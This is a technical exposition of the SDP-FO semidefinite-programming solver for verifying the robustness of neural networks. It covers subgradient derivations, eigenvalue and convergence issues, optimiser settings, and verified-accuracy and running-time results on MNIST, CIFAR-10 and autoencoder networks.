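For a fixed v, −vᵀAv is an affine function of the multipliers. By the theorem, differentiating this function at a maximising v gives a subgradient of f, which is the slope of an affine function that equals f at the current point and is nowhere above it. To prove this, suppose other multipliers give the matrix A′. Then −λmin(A′) is at least −vᵀA′v, because v is one of the vectors over which the maximum is taken.

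When the smallest eigenvalue is negative, the subgradient is

∂f/∂κᵢ = ½(1 − (N + 1)vᵢ²) and ∂f/∂λⱼ = ∂c/∂λⱼ + ½(N + 1)vᵀ(∂M/∂λⱼ)v.

These formulas are easier to read in terms of the matrix P = (N + 1)vvᵀ. The derivative in κᵢ is ½(1 − Pᵢᵢ), and the derivative in λⱼ is −qⱼ(P), the negated value of constraint j at P. A descent step therefore raises κᵢ if Pᵢᵢ exceeds 1 and raises λⱼ if P violates constraint j. If P strictly satisfies a condition, the step lowers the corresponding multiplier.

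In the one-ReLU example with λc = 1 and κ = 0, the smallest eigenvalue is −1, with eigenvector v = (1, −1, 0)/√2. The squares of its entries are ½, ½ and 0, and N + 1 = 3, so the subgradient in κ is (−¼, −¼, ½). The derivative in λc is 0 because P satisfies z² − zx = 0. A step of size 4 moves κ to (1, 1, −2), and setting the negative entry to zero gives κ = (1, 1, 0). The bound falls from 1.5 to 1, which is the true maximum.

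The step size of 4 worked by luck, and repeating it makes the bound worse. At κ = (1, 1, 0), the smallest eigenvalue is zero and v is still its eigenvector. If the solver uses the same subgradient again, it moves to (2, 2, 0), where f = 2. There the smallest eigenvalue is positive, the subgradient in κ is (½, ½, ½), and the next step returns to κ = 0. The bound then cycles through 1.5, 1 and 2 for ever. This is why the solver stores the best bound instead of returning the last one, and why convergence proofs require shrinking steps.

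The subgradient is also not zero at the solution. At κ = (1, 1, 0), both (−¼, −¼, ½) and (½, ½, ½) are subgradients, because f has a kink where the eigenvalue changes sign. Two-thirds of the first plus one-third of the second gives (0, 0, ½). A step against this subgradient would only lower κz, which is already at its lower bound of zero, so the point is optimal. Neither of the original subgradients shows this alone, so a solver that follows one eigenvector at a time cannot use the size of the subgradient as a stopping test.

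### Repeated eigenvalues

Dathathri and colleagues note that when several eigenvectors share the smallest eigenvalue, any of them gives a valid subgradient. Averages of these subgradients are also valid. The choice affects only the path of the search, but the effect can be large, because a step that helps along one eigenvector may have no effect or do harm along the others.

Repeated or nearly repeated eigenvalues are common at the start and end of the run. At the starting point, φ involves only the last hidden layer, and the rows of A for all the earlier activations are zero. For the MNIST network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, the eigenvalue zero then occurs about 1,085 times in a matrix of order 1,135, so the vector that Lanczos returns depends on its random start. Near the optimum, A has at least two eigenvalues close to zero whenever the relaxation gap is positive. The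 eigenvector can then switch between them from one step to the next, which makes the multipliers zigzag.

An inexact eigenvector causes a limited error. If vᵀAv exceeds the smallest eigenvalue by δ, the affine function built from v is still a lower bound on f, and at the current point it is ½(N + 1)δ below f. Subgradient methods with such errors still converge to within about ½(N + 1)δ of the optimum. On the CIFAR-10 classifier this quantity averaged 0.14, so Lanczos errors may account for a noticeable part of the final optimisation gap on that network.

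### The starting point is the interval bound

At λ = 0, a linear specification has the form φ = c + gᵀx, and M contains only g. The starting value is

κ₀ = Σᵢ|gᵢ| and κᵢ = |gᵢ| for every activation.

The corresponding bound is c + ½(Σ|gᵢ| + Σ|gᵢ|) = c + Σ|gᵢ|. Interval arithmetic gives the same number, because a sum of terms gᵢxᵢ with each xᵢ between −1 and 1 is at most Σ|gᵢ|. The point is feasible because

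vᵀAv = Σᵢ|gᵢ|(v₀ − sᵢvᵢ)²,

where sᵢ is the sign of gᵢ, and a sum of squares is never negative. No other κ can do better at λ = 0, since the corner of the box with xᵢ = sᵢ attains c + Σ|gᵢ|. Dathathri and colleagues reach the same formula by a different route, in which they eliminate κ₀ and minimise κᵢ + gᵢ²/κᵢ for each activation.

Before its first step, SDP-FO already has the interval bound on φ, computed from the intervals of the last hidden layer. The solver keeps the best bound it finds, so its final bound cannot be worse than this one. The formula is optimal for any λ with H(λ) = 0, a condition that excludes quadratic specifications such as the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

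In the example, φ = z − x gives κ = (2, 1, 1) and a bound of 2. The eigenvector is (1, −1, 1)/√3, so P is the table of products for x = −1 and z = 1. No ReLU produces this pair, which violates the constraint z² − zx ≤ 0 by 2. The subgradient is therefore zero in κ and −2 in λc, so a step of size ½ moves λc to 1.

This step does not lower f, which stays at 2, because the smallest eigenvalue has become positive (about 0.32) and positive eigenvalues do not contribute to f. The next step lowers κ and begins to reduce the bound. With its missing factor of ½ restored, the printed pseudocode gives 1.51 immediately because it also subtracts positive eigenvalues.

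### Smoothing with κ

κ tightens the bound at a given λ and also makes the search smoother. Without it, the factor ½(N + 1) can turn a small change in λ into a large change in the bound. Dathathri and colleagues found that κ helped mainly in the early steps.

Since the optimal bound can be reached with κ₁ to κ_N at zero, Dathathri and colleagues also tried pushing these entries towards zero, either by adding a penalty proportional to their sum or by fixing them at zero partway through the run. Both occasionally improved the final bound.

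The multipliers on the bound inequalities then have to compensate for κ, which takes time. If the solver in the example reaches κ = (1, 1, 0) and then fixes κx and κz at zero, the bound jumps from 1 to about 1.51. It returns to 1 only after the multiplier on x² ≤ 1 has grown from 0 to ½. Fixing κ late in a run could therefore waste steps, although the solver can still return the best earlier bound.

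### Optimisers, learning rates and step counts

Dathathri and colleagues observed that the objective's derivatives vary a lot in scale between types of multiplier. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, derivatives in the multipliers on z(z − y) ≤ 0 were around 1,000, although the multipliers ended up around 0.01. The plain subgradient method would need a step size of about 10⁻⁵ to move these multipliers by 0.01 per step. With the same step size, a multiplier with a derivative of 1 would move by only 0.15 in 15,000 steps.

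Adaptive optimisers avoid this by dividing each variable's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Each variable then moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the scale of its gradient. Dathathri and colleagues used two such methods, RMSProp and Adam. Adam also averages the gradient over recent steps.

| Networks | Optimiser | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adam | 15,000 |
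| Convolutional, MNIST | RMSProp | 60,000 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | RMSProp | 150,000 |

The learning rate started at 0.001 and fell tenfold twice during the run. For the fully connected networks, the rate was ten times smaller for the multipliers on z(z − y) ≤ 0. This is because with a derivative of 1,000, as above, changing a single multiplier by 0.001 changes the bound by about 1. The solver still produced meaningful bounds without this adjustment, but the optimisation was much less stable. The convolutional networks did not need the adjustment.

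The released code has different defaults. According to the jax_verify documentation, the main solver function runs Adam for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, and both ways of pushing κ to zero are off. A more configurable version can lower the learning rate on a schedule, but its default factor of 1 leaves the rate unchanged. These defaults use fewer steps than any of the published classifier experiments and never lower the rate, so the bounds will probably be looser.

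The documentation also says that dual_fun gives a valid bound for any feasible dual variables, but the function uses Lanczos by default, so the bound is guaranteed only with the option for exact eigenvalues. jax_verify offers SDP-FO alongside interval arithmetic, CROWN, linear programming and mixed-integer programming. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository was created in October 2020 and, as of July 2024, was last changed in August 2023.

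### Which parts have a guarantee

A projected subgradient method converges to the optimum of a convex problem if its steps shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, so that it can reach a distant solution. SDP-FO as run in the experiments does not meet these conditions, because its learning rate takes only three values. It also uses Adam, which can fail to converge even on simple convex problems, and approximate eigenvectors, which add further error. The evidence that the loop works is empirical. On ten test cases, its bounds came within about 0.1 of the interior-point optimum on average.

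None of this affects the validity of a proof, though a bad learning rate can loosen the bound. The eigenvalue shift, if computed reliably, gives a valid bound for any non-negative λ and κ.

For the same reason, the solver can start anywhere. The nine specifications for one image share all the network's constraints and differ only in φ, so the final multipliers for one wrong class might be a good starting point for the next. Dathathri and colleagues start at λ = 0 instead.

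The missing guarantee matters when the final bound is positive, because the specification may be false, the relaxation may be too loose, or the search may have stopped too early. Ueda and colleagues avoided first-order solvers in their study partly because heuristic step sizes and stopping rules cannot establish that a solution is optimal.

An approximate solution of the primal problem would separate the last two cases. *An Optimal-Storage Approach to Semidefinite Programming Using Approximate Complementarity*, by Ding, Yurtsever and colleagues, shows how to recover one from the dual. Given a nearly optimal dual point, we can build a nearly optimal P from the eigenvectors of A with small eigenvalues. In the example, A at κ = (1, 1, 0) has the single null vector (1, −1, 0). Scaling its outer product with itself so that the corner entry is 1 gives the table of products for x = −1 and z = 0,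 the true worst case.

If a recovered P satisfies the constraints, its objective value is a lower limit on the bound the relaxation can prove, and a positive value would show that more steps are pointless. The method is most effective for problems with few constraints. Verification problems have up to four constraints per hidden unit, so the search for P could be much larger.

### Faster methods for the same objective

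The standard analysis of the subgradient method tracks the distance to a solution y*, where y stands for all the multipliers together. With step size α and subgradient g,

‖yₜ₊₁ − y*‖² ≤ ‖yₜ − y*‖² − 2α(f(yₜ) − f*) + α²‖g‖².

A small enough step brings the multipliers closer to the solution even if f rises. If the multipliers start at distance R from the solution and no subgradient is longer than G, summing over T steps and choosing the best constant step size α shows that the best bound found is within RG/√T of the optimum. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes up to (RG/ε)² steps, and halving ε quadruples this limit.

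Nesterov's smoothing removes the kinks. It replaces the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of order n by

μ·ln Σᵢexp(λᵢ/μ),

where λ₁, …, λₙ are all its eigenvalues. This exceeds the largest eigenvalue by at most μ·ln n and has a gradient that changes gradually, so an accelerated gradient method can minimise it. Choosing μ in proportion to ε gives a step count that grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². But the gradient is a weighted average over all the eigenvectors, which in general takes a full eigendecomposition per step.

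The spectral bundle method of Helmberg and Rendl stores a small number r of eigenvectors from recent steps as the columns of a matrix V. It builds a model of f from all matrices P = (N + 1)VSVᵀ, where S is positive semidefinite with trace at most 1, and finds a candidate by minimising this model plus a penalty on the distance from the best point so far. If f falls by a large enough share of the predicted decrease, the method moves to the candidate. Otherwise it stays and adds the new eigenvector to V, which makes the model more accurate. Because S can mix several eigenvectors, a repeated eigenvalue does not cause the zigzagging of the plain method.

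For a rough estimate of the difference, assume an error of 0.1, a start at distance 1 from the solution, and a λ that is already optimal, so that only κ changes. The subgradient in κ can then have norm up to about n/2, where n = N + 1.

| Method | Steps, n = 1,135 | Steps, n = 10,001 | Eigenvectors per step | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgradient | 3 × 10⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁹ | one | N times the Lanczos steps |
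| Smoothing | 4 × 10⁴ | 4 × 10⁵ | all | N² |
| Spectral bundle | no better in general | no better in general | one or a few | N times (Lanczos steps + r) |

These are worst-case limits, and SDP-FO does far better than its limit: 15,000 steps were enough for an average error of 0.1 on the smaller network. Smoothing has a step count close to the number SDP-FO used in practice, but at five minutes per eigendecomposition, 4 × 10⁵ steps would take about four years. Smoothing also requires a μ of about 10⁻⁶ for the larger network, which is close to the rounding error of the eigenvalues in single precision.

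General worst-case bounds on the number of steps for bundle methods grow as 1/ε² at best, and as 1/ε³ with a fixed penalty. Under two conditions, the spectral bundle method eventually reduces the error by a constant factor per step. First, the ranks of A and P at the optimum must add up to n. Second, V must have at least as many columns as the rank of the optimal P. That rank is one when the relaxation is exact and has a unique solution, so a V with few columns might be enough for images on which the relaxation is tight. The main difficulty is that each step must also solve a small semidefinite program coupled with sign constraints on tens of thousands of multipliers.

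Dathathri and colleagues list these methods as promising future work that might converge faster or more reliably. jax_verify has an option, off by default, that uses Nesterov's idea of replacing the smallest eigenvalue with a softmax over eigenvalues. With Lanczos, the softmax covers only the eigenvalues that the run has found, so Nesterov's convergence rate does not directly apply.

*Fast, Scalable, Warm-Start Semidefinite Programming* (2023) lists neural network verification as a use of semidefinite programming and reports a 500-fold speed-up over the best scalable solver on an instance with more than two billion variables. There seems to be no published test of smoothing or a spectral bundle method on the verification relaxation itself. The theoretical case for the bundle method is good, but nobody appears to have shown that it needs fewer matrix-vector products than Adam on a real network.

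### Multipliers that grow without limit

All the step counts above depend on R, the distance to a solution, so they assume that a solution exists. The dual of the relaxation always has strictly feasible points, since raising κ makes A positive definite. This ensures that some matrix P attains the primal optimum. The dual optimum is also attained if the relaxation has a strictly feasible P, but otherwise it may not be.

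The reason is that an interior limits the size of the multipliers. Suppose φ is linear and a feasible P has smallest eigenvalue δ > 0. Subtracting δ from every diagonal entry except the corner leaves P positive semidefinite. It also gives every quadratic constraint a slack of at least δ, because each one contains the square of an activation with coefficient 1. For a dual point that proves the bound b, the general identity of the eigenvalue form writes b − φ(P) as a sum of non-negative terms, which include each multiplier times its slack. Therefore

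δ × (sum of the quadratic multipliers) ≤ b − φ(P).

When δ is sizeable, good bounds need only moderate multipliers, and the search cannot diverge. When δ is zero, the inequality does not limit the multipliers. The bound may then approach its optimum only as some multipliers grow without limit, as in the earlier one-variable example, where z² ≤ 0 gave the bound 1/(4κ).

SDP-FO avoids that case by treating a unit with a zero-width interval as a constant, but the example still shows how slow such a search would be. A bound of 0.01 needs κ = 25. Adam moves each multiplier by roughly the learning rate per step, so reaching 25 at a rate of 0.001 takes about 25,000 steps, more than the whole run for a fully connected network. A bound of 0.001 takes ten times as many steps. Large multipliers also magnify rounding errors. In single precision, an entry of size 10,000 has an error of up to about 0.0005,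 and an eigenvalue error of that size would shift the bound by about 0.3 for a matrix of order 1,135.

A very small interior causes nearly the same trouble as no interior. With the average eigenvalues that Ueda and colleagues measured on MNIST and b − φ(P) = 1, the inequality allows the multipliers to total as much as 50,000 for two layers and 250 million for eight, though a solver may need far smaller ones. If the average eigenvalue kept falling at the rate seen between six and eight layers, it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers, smaller than the numerical error of the test. The deeper networks may therefore have a tiny interior rather than none, but this would make little difference to a solver limited to 150,000 steps.

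## Accuracy and running time on networks not trained for verification

SDP-FO doesn't guarantee how tight its bound will be after a fixed number of steps, so the usefulness of its bounds has to be tested by experiment. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues published experiments on ten image classifiers and one autoencoder. On classifiers not trained for verification, SDP-FO proved far more images robust than linear programming did. On one network, it proved 439 of 500 images robust, while the LP relaxation proved 2. Ruling out a single wrong class for one image could take hours on a GPU, and the bounds were clearly looser on the largest networks.

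### The networks

Five of the classifiers are fully connected networks for MNIST with roughly 1,000 activations each, including the 784 pixels. MLP-SDP and MLP-LP have one hidden layer of 500 units. MLP-Adv has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, and MLP-Adv-B and MLP-Nor have two hidden layers of 100 units each. Dathathri and colleagues took the trained weights of MLP-SDP, MLP-LP and MLP-Adv from Raghunathan and colleagues, and those of MLP-Adv-B and MLP-Nor from Salman and colleagues.

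The other five networks are convolutional and come in two sizes, CNN-A and CNN-B. One is for MNIST and four are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. CNN-A has about 10,000 activations and 200,000 weights. It applies 16 and then 32 filters of 4 × 4 pixels, followed by a layer of 100 units. CNN-B has about 20,000 activations and 2 million weights. It applies 32 filters of 5 × 5 and then 128 filters of 4 × 4, both with a stride of two, followed by a layer of 250 units.

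The printed stride of 1 for CNN-A's second convolution is probably a misprint for 2. With a stride of 1 and padding at the image edges, the CIFAR-10 version would have about 15,500 activations and over 800,000 weights. A stride of 2 gives about 9,300 activations and 215,000 weights, which fits the stated sizes, and the same calculation for CNN-B also fits. If the stride is 2, the MNIST version of CNN-A has about 5,600 activations, with 28% of them in the second convolution, compared with 60% at a stride of 1.

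The suffix in a network's name describes its training:

- "Nor" networks saw only clean images.
- "Adv" networks went through adversarial training, which replaces the training images with the strongest perturbed versions that a PGD attack can find.
- "Mix" networks minimised the average of the clean and the adversarial loss.

Eight of the ten networks are verification-agnostic. The other two were trained to be verifiable, but not with the SDP relaxation that SDP-FO solves. MLP-SDP was trained to minimise the eigenvalue bound from *Certified Defenses*, and MLP-LP to minimise a bound from the LP relaxation.

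The perturbation size used in training also matters. Dathathri and colleagues found that training with a larger perturbation makes a network easier to verify at a smaller one, whatever the verifier, but lowers its accuracy on clean images. The convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were trained with ε = 0.1 and 2.2/255 respectively, equal to or slightly above the test size. Networks with the suffix "-4" were trained with 4.4/255, about twice the test size. MLP-Adv was also easier to verify for this reason, since Raghunathan and colleagues trained it with ε = 0.3 and everyone tested it at 0.1.

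### Verified accuracy

An image counts as verified if the upper bounds for all nine wrong classes are below zero. Dathathri and colleagues evaluated PGD, SDP-FO and the LP relaxation on the same 500 test images. The SDP-IP column is from Raghunathan and colleagues, and the mixed-integer column is also from earlier papers. A dash means no figure is available.

| Network | Data and ε | Agnostic | Clean | PGD | SDP-FO | SDP-IP | LP | Mixed-integer |
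|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-SDP | MNIST, 0.1 | no | 97.6 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 80 | 39.5 | 69.2 |
| MLP-LP | MNIST, 0.1 | no | 92.8 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 80 | 79.4 | – |
| MLP-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | yes | 98.4 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 82 | 26.6 | – |
| MLP-Adv-B | MNIST, 0.1 | yes | 96.8 | 84.0 | 79.2 | – | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| CNN-A-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | yes | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | – | 0.4 | – |
| MLP-Nor | MNIST, 0.05 | yes | 98.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | – | 1.8 | 6.0 |
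| CNN-A-Mix-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | yes | 67.8 | 55.6 | 47.8 | – | 26.8 | – |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | yes | 72.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 | – | 20.4 | – |
| CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | yes | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | – | 5.8 | – |
| CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | yes | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | – | 2.2 | – |

Accuracies are percentages, with a sampling error of up to about four points either way on 500 images. The PGD, SDP-FO and LP columns mostly use the same images, so the differences between them are more reliable than the individual figures.

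On networks not trained for verification, the LP relaxation proves few images safe, and SDP-FO proves far more. On CNN-A-Adv, the attack failed on 476 of the 500 images. SDP-FO proved 439 of those safe, and the LP relaxation proved 2. On CNN-A-Mix, the attack failed on 265 images, of which SDP-FO proved 198 safe and the LP relaxation proved 29.

SDP-FO's results vary much more than that comparison suggests. It verifies at least 92% of the images that survive the attack on the MNIST networks trained for robustness in some way, but only 60% on MLP-Nor and 51% on CNN-B-Adv. Size cannot explain the result on MLP-Nor, which is one of the smallest networks in the table and was tested at half the usual perturbation. Ordinary training does not push a network's scores to be stable near the data. The attack succeeds on more than half of the images even at ε = 0.05, and the rest probably survive by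 a margin so small that a slightly loose bound can cancel it.

SDP-FO's gain over the LP depends on how the network was trained. On MLP-LP the difference is 0.8 points, or four images. Doubling the training perturbation on CIFAR-10 raised the LP result for CNN-A-Mix from 5.8% to 26.8% and the SDP-FO result from 39.6% to 47.8%, while clean accuracy fell by 6.4 points. For CNN-B-Adv, the LP gained 18.2 points and SDP-FO 13.2, while clean accuracy fell by 8.3. A verification-agnostic network, meaning one trained without a verifier, can therefore be much easier to verify than another because it was trained with a larger ε.

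Mixed-integer programming verified 34.4% of images on MLP-Adv-B and 6.0% on MLP-Nor, far below SDP-FO. The method is complete, so it presumably ran out of time on most images. These results depend on the hardware and time limits of those earlier experiments, so they don't show what a mixed-integer solver could do with the hours that SDP-FO used.

### Why the interior-point column is a poor comparison

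SDP-FO appears to outperform the interior-point solver on the same relaxation by 5.2 points on MLP-SDP and by 9 on MLP-Adv. Most of the MLP-Adv difference comes from tighter starting intervals, but the MLP-SDP difference is harder to explain. A reviewer of Dathathri et al. asked about it and was not fully satisfied with the explanation that the two papers used different test images.

The reviewer's point was reasonable. Raghunathan and colleagues used 1,000 random test images. If the true rates were equal, random samples of 500 and 1,000 images would differ by 5.2 points or more only about 1% of the time. The attack results also suggest that the samples were similar, because PGD accuracy on MLP-SDP was 86.4% on the 2020 sample and 85% on the 2018 sample.

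Better intervals cannot be the reason on this network either. MLP-SDP has a single hidden layer, and Raghunathan and colleagues note that interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on the inputs to such a layer, so CROWN cannot improve on them. Dathathri and colleagues credit CROWN with almost closing the gap to PGD on all three networks from the 2018 paper, but for the same reason it cannot have done so on MLP-SDP and MLP-LP. A more likely cause is that SDP-FO bounds the activations of the last hidden layer, which the 2018 program did not. On a network with one hidden layer, that means bounding every hidden unit instead of none.

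The LP figures differ more, and neither paper explains why. On MLP-SDP, Raghunathan and colleagues certified 3% of images with the LP relaxation, while Dathathri and colleagues report 39.5%. (39.5% of 500 images is not a whole number, so the sample was different here.) With exact intervals, the LP of a one-hidden-layer network is completely determined, so both groups should have solved the same problem. A difference in the allowed inputs could explain the gap. Most MNIST pixels are black, and if perturbed pixels had to stay within the valid brightness range, a black pixel could only get brighter, which would halve its interval. But the formulas in both papers contain no such limit, so this is a guess.

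For these reasons, the SDP-IP column provides little information about the solver. A small comparison in which Dathathri and colleagues gave both solvers identical problems is more useful.

### The relaxation gap and the optimisation gap

To separate the relaxation gap from the optimisation gap, Dathathri and colleagues picked ten random MNIST images for MLP-Adv and, for each, the wrong class that came closest to being predicted under attack. They chose constraints that made the relaxation equivalent to the 2018 one, and solved it with both MOSEK and SDP-FO.

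MOSEK's bound exceeded the PGD value by 0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22. SDP-FO's bound was a further 0.10 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the solver accounts for about a ninth of the total gap between SDP-FO's bound and the PGD value. The 0.80 is an upper limit on the true average relaxation gap, because a stronger attack might have found a higher value of φ.

The ten images are probably easier than the ones that decide verified accuracy, because a verifier tends to fail where its relaxation is loosest, and an average over random images does not show this. When an image survives the attack by some margin and the verifier still fails, the relaxation gap on that image is at least as large as the margin. Raghunathan and colleagues found an average PGD margin of 1.2 on the images that they could not certify on this network, so the relaxation gap on those images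 averaged at least 1.2.

The starting intervals were the largest source of loss on MLP-Adv. Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN raised SDP-FO's verified accuracy from 83.0% to 91.2%. PGD accuracy was 93.4%, so better intervals closed 8.2 points of the original 10.4-point gap. The remaining 2.2 points include the rest of the relaxation gap, the optimisation gap, and any images on which a stronger attack would have succeeded. With the CROWN intervals, a better optimiser could therefore have gained at most 2.2 points.

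Dathathri and colleagues write in the main text that their experiments started from CROWN bounds, but in an appendix they write that the main experiments used interval arithmetic to match the 2018 relaxation. The main table reports 91.0% for MLP-Adv, which differs from the CROWN figure by one image and from the interval arithmetic figure by forty, so at least that row must have used CROWN.

There is no MOSEK solution for the convolutional networks, so we cannot tell how much of the loss is due to the solver. On CNN-A-Mix, the total gap between the proven bound and the PGD value averaged 0.60, less than the 0.90 on MLP-Adv with interval bounds, but SDP-FO still fell 13.4 points short of PGD accuracy. The effect of a gap on verified accuracy depends on the margins of the images. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 74.2% clean accuracy has many images near a class boundary, where a gap of 0.60 is enough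 to prevent a proof.

### Running time

All runs used a single P100, a data-centre graphics processor already a few years old in 2020. An instance is one image and one wrong class. Dathathri and colleagues give a maximum of roughly 15 minutes per instance on a fully connected network and 3 hours on a convolutional one. Most instances took less, because the solver can stop as soon as the bound is below zero.

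These times don't quite fit the other figures in the paper. The CIFAR-10 runs had a limit of 150,000 steps, and an eigenvalue estimate with 200 Lanczos steps took about 0.1 seconds on CNN-A-Mix. At that rate, the estimates alone would take 15,000 seconds in a full run, or more than four hours. They would take more than eight hours at the 0.2 seconds that the main text gives for a large convolutional network. A full run can finish within three hours only if each step takes at most 0.07 seconds.

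The most likely explanation is that the search used fewer Lanczos steps than the timing test. The jax_verify documentation lists defaults of 30 and 100. At the same speed per Lanczos step, using 100 would cut a full run to about two hours. The solver also cannot have checked its bound with a full eigendecomposition every 1,000 steps, another default in the released code, because on CNN-A-Mix 150 such checks at five minutes each would take 12.5 hours.

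On the fully connected networks, SDP-FO is not clearly faster than the interior-point method, SDP-IP, and any gain is small. SDP-IP's reported time is 25 minutes on a four-core processor. Dathathri and colleagues read this as the time for one instance, in which case SDP-FO's maximum of 15 minutes is 40% shorter, though on a much more powerful chip. Raghunathan and colleagues describe it as the average for an SDP computation "per example", which could also mean all nine classes together. In that case, nine SDP-FO runs of 15 minutes each would take more than five times as long as SDP-IP. SDP-FO is mainly useful for the convolutional networks, where Dathathri and colleagues had no interior-point results to compare with.

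### Verifying a whole test set

A ten-class problem has nine instances per image, so the time per instance is only a small part of the total running time. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets each have 10,000 images. If every instance ran to the maximum time, the totals on one P100 would be as follows.

| | Instances | Fully connected, 15 min | Convolutional, 3 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 9 | 2.3 hours | 27 hours |
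| 500 images | 4,500 | 47 days | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 images | 90,000 | 2.6 years | 31 years |

The instances are independent, so a hundred processors would finish the 31 years of work in under four months. By the same calculation, the five convolutional rows of the results table could have used up to 67,500 GPU-hours, or 7.7 years on one processor. Large experiments were not unusual in this field. Salman and colleagues, for example, spent more than 22 CPU-years solving LP relaxations exactly.

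Skipping unnecessary instances reduces these totals. Images that the network misclassifies or that the attack breaks don't need the verifier, which removes 47% of the images on CNN-A-Mix. For the rest, the verifier should start with the class that came closest to winning under attack, because once it fails on one class it can skip the others. If it always fails on the first class when it fails on any, the 39.6% of images that SDP-FO can prove need nine instances each and the 13.4% that it cannot prove need one each. The 10,000 images then require about 37,000 instances, or at most 12.7 years.

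The verifier takes the most time per image on those it cannot prove. A successful run can stop early, but a failing run always uses every step, since a positive bound after 50,000 steps might still fall below zero later. Stopping early also requires a reliable eigenvalue at that point. The eigendecomposition takes five minutes, so it is practical only once or twice per run, but the factorisation test would make frequent checks practical.

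*Beta-CROWN* (2021), which presents a competing verifier, gives SDP-FO's running time as 2 to 3 GPU-hours per property and 5,400 GPU-hours for 200 images, based on nine properties per image at three hours each. It reuses SDP-FO's published accuracies for lack of the resources to run the solver. Merging the nine classes into one problem, as Boyer and colleagues did for interior-point solvers, could in principle cut the work by up to a factor of nine, since SDP-FO accepts any quadratic constraints. However, the merged relaxation may be looser, and there appear to be no results for this combination.

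### The autoencoder

To test a quadratic specification, Dathathri and colleagues verified the decoder of a variational autoencoder they trained on MNIST. The encoder turns an image s into a normal distribution over short codes, with a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate.

For every code z′ whose coordinates each lie within α standard deviations of the mean, the decoded image must satisfy

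‖s − decoder(z′)‖² ≤ τ, with τ = 40.97.

The threshold τ is the median squared distance between an MNIST image and its nearest neighbour from a different class. It is generous, since an error of τ spread evenly over the 784 pixels is an error of 0.23 in every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

LP and mixed-integer solvers cannot handle the squared error directly and would first have to replace it with something linear. The baseline was interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each output pixel, assumes that every pixel takes the end of its range further from s, and adds up the squared differences. That assumption is pessimistic because the hundreds of pixels all depend on the same short code, so they cannot reach their worst values independently.

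Of 100 images, interval arithmetic verified half up to a radius of roughly α = 0.01, while SDP-FO verified half up to roughly 0.5, a radius about 50 times as large. Up to α = 0.1, SDP-FO verified nearly the same share of images as survived a PGD attack, so a better verifier could verify few additional images in that range.

The factor of 50 is a comparison with the weakest baseline available. Dathathri and colleagues report no result for CROWN-type linear bounds followed by a bound on the squared error, which would have been a harder test. A proof at α = 0.5 also covers very few of the codes that the decoder would receive when the autoencoder runs normally. The encoder's last layer has 16 outputs, presumably eight means and eight standard deviations. When the model samples a code from this distribution, each coordinate falls within half a standard deviation of its mean 38% of the time, and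 all eight do so only about once in 2,000 samples.

Each instance took less than seven hours on a P100. Each image needs only one instance, because it has a single specification rather than one per wrong class, so 100 images take at most 700 GPU-hours for each radius. If the seven hours include the final eigendecomposition, which took two hours for this network, there was time for about 90,000 search steps at 0.2 seconds each.

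### Larger networks and larger perturbations

SDP-FO's memory use grows linearly, so in principle it can run on very large networks, but Dathathri and colleagues report that the bounds become too loose before memory is the limit. The gap between PGD and SDP-FO was much larger for CNN-B than for CNN-A, and it kept growing with network size in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. They conclude that meaningful guarantees for larger networks need new ideas in either the relaxation or the optimisation. They see the method as suited to smaller models in safety-critical systems, such as learned controllers on embedded hardware.

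Their table supports this. With the smaller training perturbation, SDP-FO falls 13.4 points short of PGD accuracy on CNN-A and 31.2 points short on CNN-B. With the larger one, the gaps are 7.8 and 16.0 points. In both cases, the gap at least doubles when the number of activations doubles. The comparison is imperfect because the CNN-A networks had mixed training and the CNN-B networks had purely adversarial training. However, Dathathri and colleagues found networks with mixed training harder to verify, so this difference should have favoured CNN-B.

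CNN-B-Adv is more accurate than CNN-A-Mix on clean images (80.3% against 74.2%) and under attack (64.0% against 53.0%), but its verified accuracy is lower (32.8% against 39.6%). A developer who chose between them by verified accuracy would pick CNN-A-Mix, the smaller network, which is quite possibly less robust.

It is unknown whether the weaker results on CNN-B come from the relaxation or the solver. The relaxation may be looser because the CROWN intervals get wider when each unit adds up more uncertain inputs. But the solver also has a harder problem on CNN-B, with twice as many activations as on CNN-A and the same limit of 150,000 steps. In addition, an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁵ adds 0.1 to the bound on CNN-B, compared with 0.05 on CNN-A. Running a few CNN-B instances for several times as many steps would have been a simple way to find out, but Dathathri and colleagues do not report such a test.

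An appendix gives results for other perturbation sizes and training modes, all on CNN-A.

| Data and ε | Training, ε | Clean | PGD | SDP-FO | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adv, 0.3 | 98.6 | 80.0 | 43.4 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adv, 2.2/255 | 68.7 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adv, 4.4/255 | 56.4 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adv, 8.8/255 | 46.9 | 30.6 | 18.0 | 3.8 |
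| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mix, 8.8/255 | 56.7 | 26.4 | 9.0 | 0.1 |

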